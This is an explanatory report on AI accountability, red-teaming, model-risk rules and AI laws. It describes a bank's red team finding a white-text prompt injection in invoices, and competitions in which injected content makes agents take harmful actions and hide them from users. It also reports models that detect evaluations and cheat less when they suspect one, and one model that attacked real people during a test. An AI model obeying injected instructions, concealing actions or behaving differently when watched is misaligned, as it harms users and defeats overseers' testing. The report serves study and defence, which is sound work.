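American guidance for banks is looser. For fifteen years supervisors relied on a letter called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats it as sound practice to specify which individuals are responsible for each stage of a model's life. It also keeps "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get it changed. Banks should normally have a model validated before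 its first use, although an urgent business need can justify starting earlier with tighter limits. The principles also apply to models from vendors, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

But the new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. It would therefore cover the plumber's credit model but not the document reader that supplies her income figure. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools.

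Once the EU's human oversight duty applies, deployers will have to assign competent people to oversee each high-risk system. These people need not be the system's responsible owners. For example, a bank could meet much of the duty by assigning a trained underwriter who can overrule the model's score but has no say over its launch or budget.

### Who may waive the safeguards in Washington

The Executive Office of the President's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires every US federal agency to have a named Chief AI Officer, who can both promote AI and excuse it from safeguards. For each high-impact use, a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must look for gaps in its impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. Agencies should give the power to accept risk to trained and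 accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level. If a high-impact use lacks the required safeguards, which include testing before deployment, the agency must stop using it.

The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these safeguards for a specific system. The officer must first assess that system's risks and find in writing that the safeguard would reduce overall safety, endanger rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must confirm it every year, and must report it to the White House budget office within 30 days. The agency must normally publish a summary.

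This procedure is a demanding way to record a decision, and it identifies who made it. Its weakness is that the same officer also has to promote AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recasts Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and the memo makes them responsible for spreading AI through the agency. The equivalent at the bank would be the head of sales signing exceptions to the risk department's rules.

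Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. They had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found only one clear example of a waiver. The Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, though the department did not class the tool as high-impact. The deadline had some effect at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which reported the required details for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.

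Changing the label is easier than getting a waiver. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft assistants as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that are presumed high-impact under the rules but that officials had decided were not. About 12 per cent of some 3,600 reported uses, or roughly 430, kept the high-impact label. Officials often argued that AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which is the memo's test. Some of these decisions may well be right, but officials could make the same argument about almost any system that advises a human. Unlike a waiver, the decision does not need renewing each year.

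A Department of Homeland Security directive in force since September lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses of AI, such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still limits how the officer can waive the safeguards it requires. The bans the department added have less protection. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that the officer could lift a ban with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.

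### The moral crumple zone

A named person may also have too little power. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human closest to an automated system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system, because the blame falls on a human who had only limited control over it. Companies may create one on purpose or by accident.

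One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that engineers designed the control room and managers left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks.

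On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated both the car and the company. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path. The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but its design prevented emergency braking and left Vasquez to avoid the crash. Uber's engineers had also set the car's built-in Volvo collision warning and automatic braking to switch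 off while the test system was driving.

Vasquez was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard, and named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed:

- Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. The head of operations had that duty on top of the rest of the job.
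- In autumn 2017 the division removed the second person from each test car, which allowed it to put more cars on the road.
- Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the video. When they did look, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash.

The last finding is particularly damaging for Uber, which relied on its safety drivers' attention as the last safeguard while making it harder for them to stay attentive. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, a well-known effect called automation complacency. Uber's managers had evidence that drivers were looking at their phones, but they treated these cases as individual offences, retraining nine of the drivers and dismissing the other nine.

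Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county, took over the decision on charges (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15 reported that the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

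Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. Uber's rules prohibited phones, her training covered jaywalking pedestrians, and she had a clear view of the road. She had more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island did. But she owned very little by the tests of ownership. She could stop one car, but she had no say over the decisions to leave the second seat empty, disable the automatic braking and test at 45 miles an hour.

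Uber's later changes show what its managers could have done before the crash. Its self-driving division put a second person back in each car, monitored drivers' attention in real time, kept the Volvo's braking system active and stopped suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

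The investigation did not settle who should pay. The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in damages lawsuits, so a claimant has to prove the same failures again.

### Claims against executives personally

Some plaintiffs now sue executives as well as companies. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI includes claims against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, and the family of Adam Raine has also sued him. The claims in both suits are allegations and do not establish that Altman broke any law.

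Under American law, an executive is not liable for a company's wrongs merely because of her position, but she can be liable if she took part in them or directed them. The Raine family's allegation that Altman overruled staff on red-teaming is therefore very important to the claim against him. A record of the launch decision would be important evidence and could help either side, since it might show that an executive read a serious finding and overrode it, or that the testers never sent it to her.

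An executive who loses such a claim may still pay nothing, because companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs and damages, as far as the law allows, and buy insurance to do so. But British financial regulators do not allow a firm to pay the fines they impose on its managers.

### Does personal accountability work? Evidence from banking

Some of the best evidence that personal financial exposure changes conduct comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bank managers between 1867 and 1880, when states were passing laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages, so a banker who married after one took effect had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married earlier. Banks run by the better-protected men borrowed more relative to their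 capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The paper found no sign that the protection had increased local investment, which might have justified the extra risk.

This is good evidence on incentives, since when a banker married probably had little to do with his talent for banking. It applies only partly to AI companies. Those bankers could lose much of their family's wealth, while a modern executive usually has insurance. They also understood their financial risks fairly well, whereas a manager can fear an AI failure without knowing how to prevent it.

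The evidence on the UK regime is weaker because it comes from firms describing their own industry to their own regulator. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020, and the great majority of firms that responded thought it had improved behaviour.

One enforcement case resembles the problem of AI bought from a supplier. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 they fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Regulators thus penalised a person with real authority over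 the failure and established that he could not leave the checking to the supplier, but this took five years and his fine was small beside the bank's.

The complaint about paperwork is partly justified. A manager who may have to defend her "reasonable steps" will keep a record of them, and a cautious one may put more work into the record than into the system. Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms. Still, an accountability loop needs some of these records, and the record of the launch decision for the document reader would fit on a page.

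The risk that named owners become scapegoats is harder to dismiss. In 2016 the American bank Wells Fargo disclosed that over about five years it had dismissed some 5,300 employees for misconduct such as opening accounts that customers had not requested. Many had been under pressure to meet sales targets that executives had set. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty in 2020. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail banking division, received three years' probation in 2023 for obstructing a bank examination.

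A company could repeat this pattern with AI if it names only the people who watch the system's output. If the plumber's bank records its loan officers as the model's human overseers and names nobody above them, an investigator will start with the loan officers. The bank can avoid this by also recording who chose the model, who decided how many cases each officer must review a day, and who received the test results.

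## How a red-team test works and what it can show

The bank's tester found the white-text trick in the first week of a red-team exercise that the bank had planned a month earlier. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the idea, and AI companies later borrowed it from them. In AI, the term now also covers searching for failures that involve no attacker, such as a model giving discriminatory answers to ordinary questions.

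### Planning the exercise

The bank's two-page plan began with the harms the document reader could cause. The bank might lend against an invented income, refuse an honest applicant because the reader had misread her invoice, or show one applicant's papers to another. For each harm, the red team listed who might cause it. An applicant might doctor an invoice. A dishonest broker might submit hundreds of doctored invoices and learn from each refusal. A plumber might simply photograph her paperwork in a dark van. The team left out hackers who break into the bank's servers, because the security department already tests for them, and recorded the omission.

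Security specialists call such a list of harms and attackers a threat model. Without a specific one, testers tend to test whatever is easiest. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, five at AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON, and found that organisers more often set a broad goal, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, in the hope of varied findings. In one exercise, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because the model produced it easily. The bank therefore set aside testing hours for each harm.

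The testers worked on a copy of the system filled with invented applicants, so they couldn't approve a real loan by accident. They could see the income figure that the reader passed to the credit model, whereas a fraudster would have to guess from the bank's decision whether a trick had worked. They couldn't inspect the language model itself, which the software firm keeps secret. The plan allowed two testers three weeks and enough computing for 5,000 automated attempts. It also named the version of the reader to be tested, because the firm updates it every few months and a test in January is weak evidence about the version customers will use in June.

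### Attacking, repairing and attacking again

The testers started by hand, uploading genuine, clumsy and forged invoices and following up anything odd. Once they had found the white-text trick, they wrote a program that varied its wording, layout and language and counted how many versions worked. People are good at thinking of new kinds of attack, which programs can then repeat with variations to measure how often they succeed. But programs can also miss failures. Feffer and colleagues note that when companies use language models as attackers, another program often judges whether a reply is offensive, and it recognises only the kinds of offence in its training data.

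The bank graded each finding by how much damage it could do and how easily somebody could cause it. White text was critical because anyone with a word processor could use it and no loan officer would see it. A second finding involved no attacker. The reader read "1.200,00", the way much of Europe writes twelve hundred, as one dollar and twenty cents. The red team rated this high because it would cause honest immigrant tradespeople to be refused loans. A third finding, that the reader sometimes answered in Portuguese, was low.

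The testers attacked the repaired reader again and also ran several hundred ordinary invoices through it. A reader that flags every unusual document is harder to fool, but it may also reject the self-employed customers it was supposed to help.

The final report gave the version tested, the access the testers had, the hours they spent on each harm, and the number of attempts and successes. It listed each finding with its grade, the person responsible for the repair and the result of the retest. The most useful page when something goes wrong a year later may be the list of what nobody had tested, which included invoices in Chinese and any attack by a bank employee.

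### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of questions or tasks. It is easy to repeat and lets a buyer compare models. But its attacks go out of date, and it cannot adapt to the system being tested, whereas a red team changes its approach when an attack fails. The two work well together because the bank can keep the invoices that worked as attacks and run them as a small benchmark on every update.

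An audit checks conduct against a stated standard, such as whether the bank tested the reader and whether the right person signed the launch decision. The bank could pass an audit even if any applicant could fool the reader. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about their weaknesses. Engineers who expect to be graded have a reason not to mention the parts that worry them.

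In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for faults they find, usually in a product already in use. This can attract hundreds of people with unusual skills, and the company pays only for results. However, they choose where to look, and the company doesn't know how many hours they searched without finding anything. A month with few reports may mean that the product has few faults, or that people searched it less because another company was offering more money.

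### Testing the model and testing the product

The software firm and the bank can both red-team the document reader, but they can test different things. The firm can use thousands of document types to test whether its language model obeys instructions hidden in them, but it can't find out whether this bank's clerks notice that an income of $9,000 doesn't match the payments into an account. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience with its own products, describes red-teaming as an attempt to go beyond tests of the model by imitating real attacks on the whole system.

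The two kinds of test can give opposite results. White text fooled the reader on most invoices, yet the product might be fairly safe if the clerks catch nearly all the false figures. A model that passes every test the developer runs may become dangerous when a deployer connects it to a tool that sends loan approvals.

Connecting a model to outside material makes it much easier to attack. A direct attack comes from the person typing to the model. An indirect attack, usually called an indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents, in which indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time on average and direct ones 5.7 per cent. A developer that tested only conversations would miss the more successful type. The deployer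 often decides what the model will read, so it has to test for indirect attacks even if the developer has tested carefully.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the testers try 300 new invoices on the repaired reader and none of them fools it. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at any higher failure rate it would be smaller. Statisticians would therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives approximately the same limit.

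The bound is an upper limit, so the real rate may be much lower or even zero. But with a limit of 1 per cent, a system with many users could still fail many times.

| Clean trials, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
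| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank that reads 2,000 invoices a month could accept the result in the second row, particularly if clerks check the large loans. That result would not be acceptable for a chatbot used a million times a day if the failure is encouraging a suicide. The developer would need about three million trials without a failure to show that this happens no more than once a day, and somebody would have to judge the answers.

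The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to a single trial than to 300, because a fix that stops one will probably stop most of the others. Testers who use neat, typed invoices learn little about how the system handles invoices photographed in a van.

Attackers deliberately break the second assumption. They keep what works, change what doesn't and share what they learn, rather than drawing attempts at random from the same pool as the testers. Even without learning, a fraudster with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts, and can then reuse the successful version. This is a good reason for the bank to limit how many documents one applicant can upload. That limit is a safeguard in the product, so it would not be covered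 by a test of the model.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past defences that researchers had published. In one part of the study, people competed for cash prizes by attacking 10 models and five defences. Their attacks counted as successes only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, a harder standard than the one for the study's automated attacks.

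A failure is much easier to interpret than a clean result. One invoice that fools the reader proves that the weakness exists, and it doesn't matter much how many attempts the testers needed to find it.

### Evidence from competitions and government testers

Public competitions bring in far more attackers than any bank could hire. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent doing an innocent job read something the attacker had partly written. The attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, give no sign of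 this in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an agent sorting emails mark an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with some successes against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, and the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. A tester who stops after a few days without a success therefore can't assume that further testing would have found none. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who makes about 140 independent attempts has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

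Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, while real attackers would have to find this out. But the rates also count practice attempts that nobody submitted for judging, which lowers them. Of the roughly 68,000 submitted attempts, about one in eight succeeded. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they may rank differently when customers use them.

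The contest also suggests that the choice of testers matters, because a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Feffer and colleagues saw something similar in their six exercises, where members of the public with limited time tried easy attacks and left complicated risks untested, while specialists explored their chosen risks in more detail. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so a bank should include attacks that others have discovered. Other attacks don't transfer as widely. The organisers published 95 that had worked on the Chinese model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

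*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on an earlier, larger competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Just over 62,000 of these succeeded, or roughly 3.4 per cent. Using a selected set of the successful attacks, the organisers could produce nearly every forbidden behaviour in most models within ten tries, including in models that had not been part of the competition. The overall success rate therefore understates the danger from a person who starts with the best of everyone else's attacks.

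These models are now old by industry standards. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection. Government testers have also seen defences improve. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to the UK government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

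Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way, and several hours of skilled work is not a great obstacle to a determined criminal. But the time needed to break a system is more informative than a pass or a fail. A deployer can use it to compare versions even when all of them are eventually broken, and can weigh it against what an attacker would gain.

### Models that recognise a test

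Red teams also test how a model behaves when nobody is trying to trick it, for example whether an agent cheats on a task or leaves its sandbox when it could. These tests depend on the model behaving as it would in real use. In December 2026, AISI reported on a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that it had examined before release. In 96 per cent of cases in one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) and comes from the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

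A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is, or changed its behaviour as a result. It would help to know how often the same model considers this during ordinary work, because if it does so nearly as often there, its suspicion can't help it much in telling a test from a real job. Still, the finding makes a clean result weaker evidence of good behaviour. If the model suspected a test in nearly all of 300 clean trials, those trials put a limit on how often it misbehaves when it suspects a test. They provide much less evidence about how often it misbehaves when it doesn't, and running 3,000 more would not help.

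There is some evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single, rather obvious test, but a buyer who saw only the 7 per cent figure would badly misjudge the model.

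In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern when they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate. Correctly describing the test's purpose changed the rate substantially, and a false description moved it in the opposite direction. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real work. For instance, a model may mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and carry on despite a warning that it would follow in real work.

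Test awareness makes a model look safer than it is in some tests and worse in others, so nobody can correct for it by marking every model down by a fixed amount. Developers could measure the effect for each model, but they don't always do so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own audit found signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The company gave little indication of whether those choices had become better or worse.

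Counting how often a model mentions being tested may not show how often it suspects a test. Forkast reported that the testing organisation Apollo Research found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have left more of its suspicions unwritten. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

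A failure in a red-team test keeps most of its value as evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a failure by saying that the model knew it was being tested.

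Making tests from real work can reduce the problem. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes replaying the beginnings of earlier real conversations to a new model before its release. Models seem much less likely to suspect a test in this setting. OpenAI recorded its predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in use, so that it could check them later. But the method only works for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample, so it can't replace a deliberate search for rare disasters.

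Whether the system can recognise a test probably matters less for the bank's document reader, where the main question is whether a forged invoice works. The bank could still slip a few forgeries from invented applicants into the ordinary queue, which would make the test harder for both the document reader and the clerks to recognise.

### The "security theatre" criticism

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible AI risk "verges on security theater", a precaution that reassures people without protecting them. Politicians and companies were promoting red-teaming heavily at the time. A US presidential order of October 2023, since revoked, mentioned it eight times. The order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, but the definition did not specify who should take part, what they should look for or what anyone had to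 do with the results.

The six exercises varied just as widely. Some consisted of a single round, while others used early findings to decide what to examine next. Specific examples of bad behaviour were published from only three, and the full set of 38,961 attacks from only one of those. There was no standard for reporting, so an outsider often couldn't tell a serious search from a cursory one. Companies had some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of an unrepaired weakness helps attackers, but secrecy also protects a company that barely searched for weaknesses.

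Most of these complaints are about things a rule could require. Feffer and colleagues themselves proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after a test, covering the version tested, the threat model, the testers' access and resources, who sees the report, and who must make the repairs. A company that has to answer them in writing will find it harder to pass off a weak test as a strong one.

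Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". This carefully worded claim reports the result of a search and doesn't promise that no such jailbreak exists. To judge it, a customer needs to know how long the search lasted, who carried it out, and how severe a jailbreak must be for Anthropic to call it critical. A reporting rule could require companies to put those facts next to the claim and share technical details only with people who need them to make repairs.

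Reporting rules help less when a test examines the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models, and that red-teaming is only a small part of the tools a company needs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, because each has gaps. The bank's original credit model had a fault that could do harm without an attacker. A red team hired only to trick the model might have spent three weeks forging payslips without checking how many of the bank's customers receive payslips.

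## Which laws require red-teaming, and of which systems

No AI law required the bank to red-team its document reader. Among the main AI laws of the European Union, South Korea and the United States, only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, and it applies to developers of the largest general-purpose models. The other laws require a different kind of assessment or require developers to publish and follow their own safety plans.

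Lawmakers decide which systems to regulate more strictly either by use, such as hiring, lending, health care or public benefits, or by capability, which they usually estimate from the computing power used to train a model. Lawyers at Latham & Watkins draw this contrast between California's SB 53, which focuses on frontier models, and Colorado's original AI act, which focused on high-risk systems.

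### Choosing systems by their use

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit scoring and public benefits. Medical AI mostly comes under Annex I.

A system in one of these areas is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, gives the example of a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, which fairly describes the bank's document reader. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and the document reader arguably does that when it works out a plumber's income from her invoices, so it is debatable whether this part, which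 failed the red-team test, is high-risk.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines a system as "high-impact AI" if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and operates in a listed area. These areas include hiring, loan screening, health care, eligibility for public services, drinking water and nuclear facilities. Companies must check in advance whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm.

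The White House memo M-25-21 also uses the term "high-impact", but it binds only US federal agencies. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. General wording like this covers uses that nobody thought to list, but it also leaves officials room to argue that their systems don't qualify, as some agencies did.

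Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill from June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact systems" but left the definition of that term to later regulations, so companies couldn't tell whether the bill would cover them. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed listing seven classes in the bill, including employment decisions, health care, and the ranking and moderation of online content. The EU and Korean lists have no general equivalent of that last class. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, with the definition still unsettled.

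A list of uses misses harm from uses that look harmless. None of these lists includes keeping a lonely person company, so the chatbots in the lawsuits by Megan Garcia and Michael Lines would probably fall outside all of them. A general-purpose model also has no particular use when its developer releases it. A law based on use starts to apply only once somebody puts the model to a particular use, and by then the developer has made most of the choices that determine how easily an attacker can manipulate it.

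### Choosing models by their capability

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, as lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine point out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Performing that many would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each run 10¹⁵ operations a second. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

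The count includes later training as well as the original run. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model is therefore a frontier model, even though neither stage passed the threshold alone. A big bank that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the computing power the bank itself used.

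The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This applies whatever the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. South Korea has a separate safety duty for very large models, and the decree that implements its act sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

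Computing power has practical advantages as a test of whether a law applies, because a developer can work out the answer before training and outsiders can roughly estimate the computing power used. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can know whether the law covers it and whether others can verify this.

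Computing power measures danger only indirectly. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledges that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. The first version of New York's RAISE Act partly addressed this by covering smaller models that a developer had trained on the outputs of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The final version dropped distilled models.

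A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. It can come to include large models that are no longer especially capable, while still missing small ones that are. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts' projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ has the same problem sooner. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising it, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and adding criteria based on what a model can do.

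The revenue test is odder, because a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a frontier model without becoming a large frontier developer. In California it would have to publish a basic description of the model and report critical safety incidents, but would not need a safety framework. A developer whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes "large" only in 2028.

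These state laws also cover only a narrow range of harms. They define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide and a model that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of applicants.

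### What the texts require

| Law | Systems it covers | Type of duty | What the text requires | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Evaluate the model, attack it and document the tests; assess and reduce systemic risks | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses and regulated products | Other assessment | Test against measures set in advance; resist attacks | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
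| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Very large models | Other assessment | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; send the results to the ministry | Since January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Other assessment | Manage risks, protect users, supervise the system and keep records | Since January 2026 |
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies' high-impact uses | Other assessment | Test before deployment; assess impact; monitor | Since April 2026 |
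| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers' models | Own plan | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise the results of risk assessments | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers' models | Own plan | Much the same as California, "in detail" | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers' models | Own plan | Much the same as California, with an outside audit | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

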